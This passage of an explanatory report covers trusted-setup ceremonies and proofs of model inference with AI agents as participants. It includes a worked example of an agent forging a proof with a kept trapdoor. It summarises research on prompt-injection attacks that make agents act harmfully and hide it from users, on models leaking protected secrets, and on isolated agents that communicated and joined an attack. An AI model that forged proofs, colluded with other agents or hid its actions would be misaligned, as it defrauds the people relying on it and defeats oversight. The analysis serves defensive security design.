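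Developers also change their commitment schemes. *Jolt Atlas* (2026) adapts Jolt, a general-purpose proof system, to machine learning and replaces its transparent commitments with HyperKZG, whose short proofs are easier to check on a blockchain. Jolt itself has since moved from elliptic curves to lattice-based cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers, according to a16z crypto's *Entering the era of lattice SNARKs*. A paper's description of its setup can also be misleading. Yunxiao Wang's *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) promises a system with no trusted setup, but also describes its string as universal and updatable, terms for a string with a trapdoor.

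Developers who need a string can reuse an existing one. The comments in nova_snark's *ptau.rs*, part of a library that supports HyperKZG, recommend the files from Perpetual Powers of Tau for production use. Axiom's *KZG Trusted Setup* identifies the file from that ceremony that Axiom's circuits use and explains how to verify the file's conversion to Axiom's format.

The software must then load the right file. Zellic's *Setup*, part of a security audit of a proof toolkit from Brevis, found that the toolkit used a downloaded string without checking where it came from. Zellic recommended comparing the file's hash with a list of known hashes. An agent could do this almost instantly, whereas checking the string itself is slow. Baghery (2025), in *Trust, But Verify When Using the Powers of Tau*, cites an estimate of 55 minutes to verify one update to a string large enough for about two million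 multiplications.

### A false score from the right model

Suppose agent A wants to know whether a supplier is safe to pay. It buys a score from agent B, computed with a model they have both agreed on. An auditor they trust has confirmed that the published commitment belongs to that model. But B made the reference string alone and kept the secret τ, and the supplier has bribed B's operator.

The model approves suppliers that score at least 15. Its last step adds two numbers, which are 8 and 2 for this supplier, so the true score is 10. The example again uses arithmetic modulo 101 with τ = 4, and shows the numbers that would normally be hidden.

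B encodes the two numbers in the polynomial 5 + 3X, which equals 8 at X = 1 and 2 at X = −1. Their sum is twice the polynomial's value at zero, or 2·5 = 10. To prove this, an honest B would subtract the 5, divide the remaining 3X by X, and publish a point that hides the quotient, 3. In ZKTorch's check for sums, the verifier confirms that

commitment − half the claimed sum = quotient·τ.

The commitment hides 5 + 3·4 = 17, so the check is 17 − 5 = 3·4, and both sides equal 12.

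B instead claims the score is 20. The left side becomes 17 − 10 = 7, so B needs a number that gives 7 when multiplied by 4. It publishes 27, because 27·4 = 108, which is 7 modulo 101. Without τ, B would need a polynomial that gives 3X − 5 when multiplied by X, and there isn't one.

A's verification passes because the question, the model's commitment and the verification key are the ones they agreed on. Every other part of the proof is genuine. A approves the supplier and has a valid-looking proof that the agreed model's answer was to approve.

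B doesn't even have to run the model, because τ also lets it prove an answer it has made up.

A would have to look outside the proof for evidence of the fraud. The auditor has the weights and could run the same whole-number version of the model on the same input. If the model always gives the same output for the same input, a result of 10 would show that B's proof is false. If another agent, C, proves a score of 10 with the same string, the two accepted proofs contradict each other, which shows that somebody has broken the system but not whether it was B or C. Asking B again under another name helps only if B forgets its earlier false answer and gives a different one. If the supplier later takes the money and disappears, that is only weak evidence against B, since an honestly run model can also be wrong.

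A could have prevented the forgery by insisting on a string from a ceremony it trusts, or by making the string itself. If A made the string, B could check that it was well formed, to keep the weights private. But A would know τ, so nobody else should accept these proofs as evidence in a dispute between A and B.

### What a sound proof leaves open

Even if nobody knows τ, A still has to find out whether the commitment it agreed to is for the right model. Lim and Yong point out that a commitment identifies particular weights, not a marketing name. If B supplied the commitment, B could have committed to a cheaper model's weights under the expensive model's name.

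The whole-number version of a model can also behave differently from the original. In Lim and Yong's early tests, the whole-number version of TinyLlama, a small language model, produced nonsense because it kept too little precision. A proof that the model had produced this output could still have been valid. After Lim and Yong fixed the problem, the whole-number version chose the same next token as the original about 85% of the time.

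Some systems save time by checking only part of a run. Lim and Yong's prototype committed to all 163 sections of a run of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, but proved only the first, the last and three chosen at random from the rest. This took 21 minutes and produced a 4.34 MiB proof, but a false middle section had only a 3 in 161 chance (1.9%) of being checked. If the random choice depends only on data that B controls, B can keep changing the data until the choice misses the false section. On GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. Lim and Yong therefore say the randomness should come from an outside source after B has fixed its commitments.

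*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method that needs less computation. It commits to a run with hashes and reveals only some of the values, so it needs no trapdoor. Verification takes about 12 milliseconds. *TensorCommitments* (2026) adds only about 1% to the time of a run on Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, but it does need a trusted setup, because it starts from an 80.6-megabyte string with a trapdoor.

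A complete and sound proof doesn't show that the model is safe. If someone has trained the model to approve a certain supplier, it will also do so in a proven run, and hidden weights make this harder to discover. The proof also doesn't show that the inputs were true. If the supplier's accounts are fake, B can still honestly prove the score that the model gave them.

Finally, the proof doesn't show what an agent did with the answer. Agent A could receive a proven score of 10 and pay the supplier anyway. A payment program could require proof of a passing score before it releases the money, but this would control only payments that go through that program.

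### Trusting a chip maker instead

The common alternative is for B to run the model in a trusted execution environment and send A the processor's attestation. This avoids turning the model into a circuit and spending 44 minutes proving a short run.

A no longer has to trust that strangers deleted their secrets, but it has to trust the chip maker's keys and firmware and whoever has physical access to the machine, who may be B. With a stolen attestation key, B could vouch for a false answer, much as it could forge a proof if it knew τ.

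Attestation leaves many of the same questions unanswered. According to *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), an agent whose program has been attested can still acquire new tools without telling anyone.

*VET Your Agent* (2025) compares proofs, attestation and rerunning the computation, and concludes that none is sufficient for today's agents that use a language model through a company's online service. Such an agent's operator doesn't control the machine that runs the model, so the company would have to provide the evidence. The paper considers proofs more suitable for an agent's local tools and smaller models, and attestation more suitable for open models that the operator runs.

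### How much is in use?

Companies already make proofs of model inference, but there is little evidence that agents buy and sell them. In a June 2026 press release, Lagrange Labs claimed that DeepProve had generated over 12 million proofs, covering about 3 million inferences. The company says developers can use the system for agents.

Ethereum developers have proposed a standard called ERC-8004 to help agents decide whom to trust. *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) describes its three public registries, which record agents' identities, feedback about them, and the results of checks on their work. The third registry could record that somebody verified a proof from B. But a forged proof would also pass verification, so the record would be no more reliable than the proof itself.

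The registries have seen little real use so far. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) cites two studies of ERC-8004 from the same year. One found that many registrations were placeholders rather than active agents. The other found many registrations but little activity behind most of them.

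## Can AI agents supply the honest participant?

An AI agent can contribute to a ceremony as easily as a person can, since it only has to run a program. It counts as honest by the same standard as a person. But an agent doesn't own the machine it runs on. Its operator, the company that hosts it and the company that supplies its language model may all be able to see what it does. If one of them copies the secret, the agent's honesty doesn't protect the setup.

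A group of agents satisfies the one-honest-participant assumption only if at least one agent's secret stays hidden from everyone who runs that agent, every copy of the secret disappears, and the final string includes that agent's contribution. Outsiders can't tell which agent this is, so they also need some reason to think that the agents won't all fail together. A single honest act must also be enough to protect the task.

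### Who can read an agent's secret

A cloud company can read the memory of the machines it rents out, including an agent's context (the instructions, messages and command results that its language model works from). *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) points out that protections in the agent's own software don't prevent this.

People who rent computers have the same problem. Self, a project for passport-based proofs, recommends that ceremony participants contribute from a large rented machine and suggests one of Amazon's. Participants who follow this advice all share a host. But a person can use a laptop at home instead, while an agent usually runs wherever its operator put it.

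*AgenTEE* (2026) describes how to shield an agent from its host by running the agent, the language model and other programs in separate protected environments, each with its own attestation. Users then have to trust the chip maker, whose hardware has the weaknesses described earlier. They also have to know which code the attestation refers to, which is difficult if the agent's code is private, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes.

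A ceremony can avoid the problem of private code by having a small published program handle the secret. The agent starts the program and gets back only the finished string, so the secret never reaches its language model.

The program should also draw the secret, because language models are bad at generating random numbers. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) found that models trained to be helpful assistants pick 7 far too often. *FLIPS* (2026) uses such biases to identify a model from the "random" sequences it writes. An attacker who knew which model an agent used could start by trying the numbers that model produces most often.

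A model given a secret can also leak it without stating it. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) told eight commercial models to protect a number, and all eight refused to reveal it when asked directly. The researchers also gave the models ordinary, unrelated tasks and trained small decoders to work out the number from each model's answers.

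The researchers' best attacks recovered every two-digit number from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 82% of the four-digit numbers from Opus. For eight-digit numbers, the attacks got 41% of Gemini's digits right, compared with 10% for guessing. The researchers think this happens because a model avoids the value it is protecting, so an attacker can infer the value from its absence in the answers.

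A 256-bit secret has up to 78 digits, far more than the eight in the longest test. The attacker also needs answers that the agent wrote while the secret was in its context, and a ceremony participant has no reason to answer questions then. The attack is more dangerous for agents that hold a password or signing key for months.

### Copies the agent can't delete

If an agent runs a program that prints the secret on the screen, the secret becomes part of the agent's conversation with its language model. In many systems, the agent's software sends the whole conversation to the model again at every step, so if the agent takes ten more steps, the model provider receives the secret ten more times. The agent can delete the file that held the secret, but not the provider's logs.

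Forough and colleagues list other places where an agent's data can survive, including the conversation history, the cache that saves the model from reprocessing earlier text, and the searchable databases that agents use as long-term memory.

Operators have good reasons to keep such records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, that OpenAI still had weeks after an incident. Without them, the outside investigators would have had much less evidence. But if one of the transcripts had contained a ceremony secret, the agent could not honestly have claimed that the secret was gone.

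A host can also save a snapshot, a copy of a machine's entire memory, without the agent noticing. A snapshot taken during the calculation would contain the secret. Even an earlier one can be dangerous if the random-number generator has already collected its randomness, because a second machine started from that snapshot might draw the same secret. The agent can't tell from the commands it ran whether the host kept a snapshot.

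### A hundred agents on three hosts

Suppose 100 agents contribute to a ceremony from three hosts, and each host can read its own agents' secrets. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of compromising each host, the probability that the attacker gets every secret is 0.1³, or 0.001. The probability would be the same with three participants who each had an independent 10% chance of failing.

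The table shows how the risk changes with the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Chance that the attacker gets every secret |
|---|---|
| 100 agents, each on its own independent host | 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ |
| 100 agents on three hosts | 0.1% |
| 1,000 agents on the same three hosts | 0.1% |
| 100 agents on four hosts | 0.01% |
| 100 agents on three hosts, with one program that has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw | 1.1% |
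| 100 agents on three hosts, with one model provider that sees every secret and has a 10% chance of a breach | 10.1% |

If agents can also fail individually, the risk depends on how they are divided among the hosts. Suppose each agent has a 50% chance of leaking its secret by itself. With about 33 agents on each host, the risk stays at 0.1%. If one host has 98 agents and the other two have one each, the risk rises to 3%, because the attacker has a 55% chance of getting the secret of each agent that is alone on its host.

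Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, came close to being a single host. It had 1.5 million registered agents but only 17,000 human owners, according to *Hacking Moltbook* by the security company Wiz. Wiz found that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's database. Fortune (2026) reports that the database exposed API keys, which work like passwords for software, for 1.5 million agents. If those agents had stored ceremony secrets there, one intruder could have collected them all.

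### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Agents on separate hosts can still fail together if their language models behave alike. Most of the evidence on this comes from test questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while random choices would have matched 33% of the time. In a second set, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different companies. A model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

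Accurate models often agree because they are usually right, so researchers have to correct for this. Two models that are each right 90% of the time would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions by chance. If they do so on 91%, their agreement is halfway between chance and perfect: (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, refined this score to account for which wrong answers the models chose and how confident they were. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, so better models may be less independent of one another.

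However, comparing models in pairs can't show how often they all fail together, which is what matters in a ceremony. Suppose agents A and B each fail half the time, independently. Agent C could fail exactly when one of them fails and the other succeeds, so the three never fail together. Or C could fail exactly when A and B both fail or both succeed, so all three fail together 25% of the time. In both cases, each agent fails half the time and every pair looks independent.

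*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured how often models fail together. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%). A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of language models predicted only 2.1%. With so few joint failures, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and any problem with a faulty answer key would also count as a joint failure. Still, using 67 models did not bring the rate close to zero.

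Software mistakes are more relevant because agents might write the programs a ceremony uses. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared programs from 12 models on 224 problems in five programming languages. The programs often failed on the same inputs, as Knight and Leveson's student programs had. Majority voting improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the failures had been independent. Changing the prompts made almost no difference.

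Extra versions can still help. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which voting among three agent-written versions reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. But the paper warns that using different companies' models is weak evidence of independence, because these companies train on overlapping data, sometimes build on the same models, and use the same tests. It recommends measuring independence again whenever a model changes.

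### From wrong answers to leaked secrets

An error rate from these tests doesn't measure the chance that a ceremony fails, because a wrong answer to a mathematics question doesn't leak a secret, and even a model that answers everything correctly may be running on a compromised host. The results matter mainly where an agent has to use judgement, for instance when it reviews the ceremony's software or decides whether to follow a suspicious instruction.

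The experiment by Fairoze and colleagues is closer to the question because it tested whether models could keep a secret. Six of the eight models, from four companies, leaked a substantial amount about secret four-digit numbers. GPT-5.4 nano and Grok 4.1 Fast resisted, but GPT-5.4 and Grok 4, from the same companies, leaked, so the company behind a model was a poor guide to whether it could keep a secret.

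Malicious instructions are another shared risk, because all the agents in a ceremony may read the same web page. If someone added a line to that page telling contributors to turn on detailed logging, many agents might obey it. Planting instructions in a document for a model to read is called indirect prompt injection.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers then tried a sample of the successful attacks on the other models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. One template, which tells the agent it is in a simulation, worked on nine models.

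These figures probably overstate the risk in ordinary use, because the attackers could read the conversation first and knew which action they had to cause. They could also adapt an attack from one model to another, which may have made attacks seem to transfer more easily. The figures are still better evidence about a ceremony than shared mistakes on exam questions are, because the attacks made agents take harmful actions and hide them from the user.

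Agents can also pass an attack to one another. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which one malicious image spread to more than a million simulated agents through their normal messages. Ceremony participants don't need to exchange such messages, so organisers can try to isolate them. Isolation doesn't always work. METR found that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that many of them had joined a single attack.

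### Getting into the final string

Agents are well suited to checking that their contributions were included. An early contributor may have to verify thousands of later proofs, which a person is likely to skip.

But an agent first has to get a turn to contribute. Galactica's *Ceremony Infrastructure* describes P0tion, a program that several ceremonies have used to manage the queue, schedule contributions and temporarily store the files. Cycles, another project, auctions each slot to the highest bidder who is connected at the time. The organisers give participants their bidding tokens, so they could favour some of them.

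The host can also deceive the agent. It could withhold the agent's contribution and show the agent a fake transcript that includes it. To guard against this, the agent can publish the hash of its contribution so that someone on a different host can look for it in the real transcript.

### Tasks that need only one honest act

The one-honest-participant assumption fits drawing a random number together as well as it fits making setup parameters. Suppose five agents must choose which of 20 payments, numbered 0 to 19, a person will audit. Each agent commits to a number in that range. They then reveal their numbers, add them up and divide by 20, and the remainder is the number of the payment to audit. If the agents chose 3, 17, 8, 11 and 6, the total is 45 and the person audits payment 5.

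If one agent chose its number at random and kept it secret until the others had committed, all 20 payments were equally likely. The group also needs a rule for agents who refuse to reveal their numbers, as Alice could in the coin toss over the phone.

The one-honest-participant assumption doesn't apply to voting among models, because the group has to recognise the right answer. An honest ceremony participant protects the string even if nobody knows who it is, but a lone model with the right answer is outvoted. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

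Monitoring has a similar problem. Suppose 15 agents watch another agent for wrongdoing, and one of them raises an alarm. If the operator ignores single alarms, one honest monitor achieves nothing. If any alarm stops the work, a dishonest monitor can stop it at will, and honest ones will stop it by mistake. If each monitor independently had a 5% chance of raising a false alarm on a harmless task, they would stop 54% of harmless tasks.

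Others don't have to trust a monitor or reviewer who can provide evidence. The Ethereum Foundation's *Triage is the product* (2026) describes many AI agents searching the same code for bugs. They turn each suspicion into a testable claim, then try to build a reproducer, a test that makes the bug appear. Anyone can run the test, so one honest agent is enough if it finds the bug and somebody checks its work.

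| Task | Is one honest agent enough? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Making setup parameters | yes | its secret protects the string even if nobody knows which agent was honest |
| Drawing a random number | yes, with a rule for refusals | its number makes the total unpredictable |
| Finding a bug | yes, if it finds one and can show it | others can run the test |
| Voting on an answer | no | the others can outvote it |
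| Reviewing or monitoring without evidence | no | somebody has to believe it over the others |

Having a committee rerun a calculation also belongs with voting, because it needs an honest majority, as *VET Your Agent* notes.

### Names, owners and hosts

A ceremony with AI participants would attract Sybil identities, since agents are very easy to copy. Wiz reported that anyone could register millions of agents on Moltbook with a simple program, and that the site couldn't tell whether an "agent" was an AI or a person with a script.

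In a ceremony, outsiders need to know who controls each contributor and what it shares with the others, whether the contributor is a person or an AI. *VET Your Agent* proposes an identity document that includes a hash of the agent. Matching hashes would show that two agents were copies, but one owner could still run several agents with different hashes.

A document that also named the owner, host, model and provider would be more useful, because outsiders could group agents likely to fail together. Attestation could support some of these details, but an owner could still lie about the rest. The World Wide Web Consortium has started a group to work on declarations and assurance for agents, according to its *Call for Participation in Agent Declaration and Assurance Community Group*.

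### Adding people to the group

People may fail in more varied ways than models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Among human forecasters, the correlation is typically between 0.1 and 0.3. Forecasting is very different from guarding a secret, but a person can also add variety by using a separate computer and a program that none of the agents uses.

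How much this helps depends on what the agents share. The next table compares adding a fourth host with adding one person who works offline, uses separate software and has a 50% chance of failing.

| | Three hosts | With a fourth host | With one person instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared flaw | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| 1% chance of a flaw in all the agents' software | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.55% |

If the agents' software might be flawed, even a fairly careless person adds more security than another host full of agents. But that advantage disappears if the person asks an AI assistant to set everything up with the same program on the same cloud service.

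### When the relying agent contributes

An agent that will rely on the string can contribute to it, but the agent has to assume that its host didn't copy the secret. It therefore gets a weaker assurance than a person who controls their own computer.

This may not matter much for the agent's own protection. A host that can take full control of the agent doesn't need to forge a proof, because it can change the result of the agent's verification or send the payment itself. Contributing still protects the agent from everyone else in the ceremony. The danger is that the host may not keep its records private. Someone with no control over the agent could later find the secret in an old log and use it to forge proofs, if the other participants' secrets had also leaked.

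If 100 companies each want this assurance, each needs a contribution from a machine it trusts. One contribution from a shared provider would leave all of them relying on that provider.

### Could agents be better participants than people?

People make mistakes that an agent could avoid. Van Valkenburgh, for example, miscopied two strings in Zcash's first ceremony. An agent can start on a blank machine, follow a long checklist exactly and then shut down, after which nobody can threaten or bribe it. Organisers could also run agents in several countries much more easily than they could recruit volunteers there.

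An ordinary script also has most of these advantages, and it is much easier to inspect than a language model with billions of weights. An agent could notice something suspicious that a script would miss, but the same flexibility lets a malicious instruction change what it does. Even after the agent is shut down, an attacker can bribe its operator, who may have the logs and a snapshot.

The case for using agents is stronger before the ceremony starts. Hornby used Claude Opus 4.8 to find the Orchard flaw after years of expert review had missed it, and similar searches could reduce the chance that a ceremony's software contains a fatal bug. Agents could also write additional contribution programs, although organisers would have to test whether these fail independently. Other people can check the bug report or the code, so they don't have to trust the agent as they would if it held a secret.
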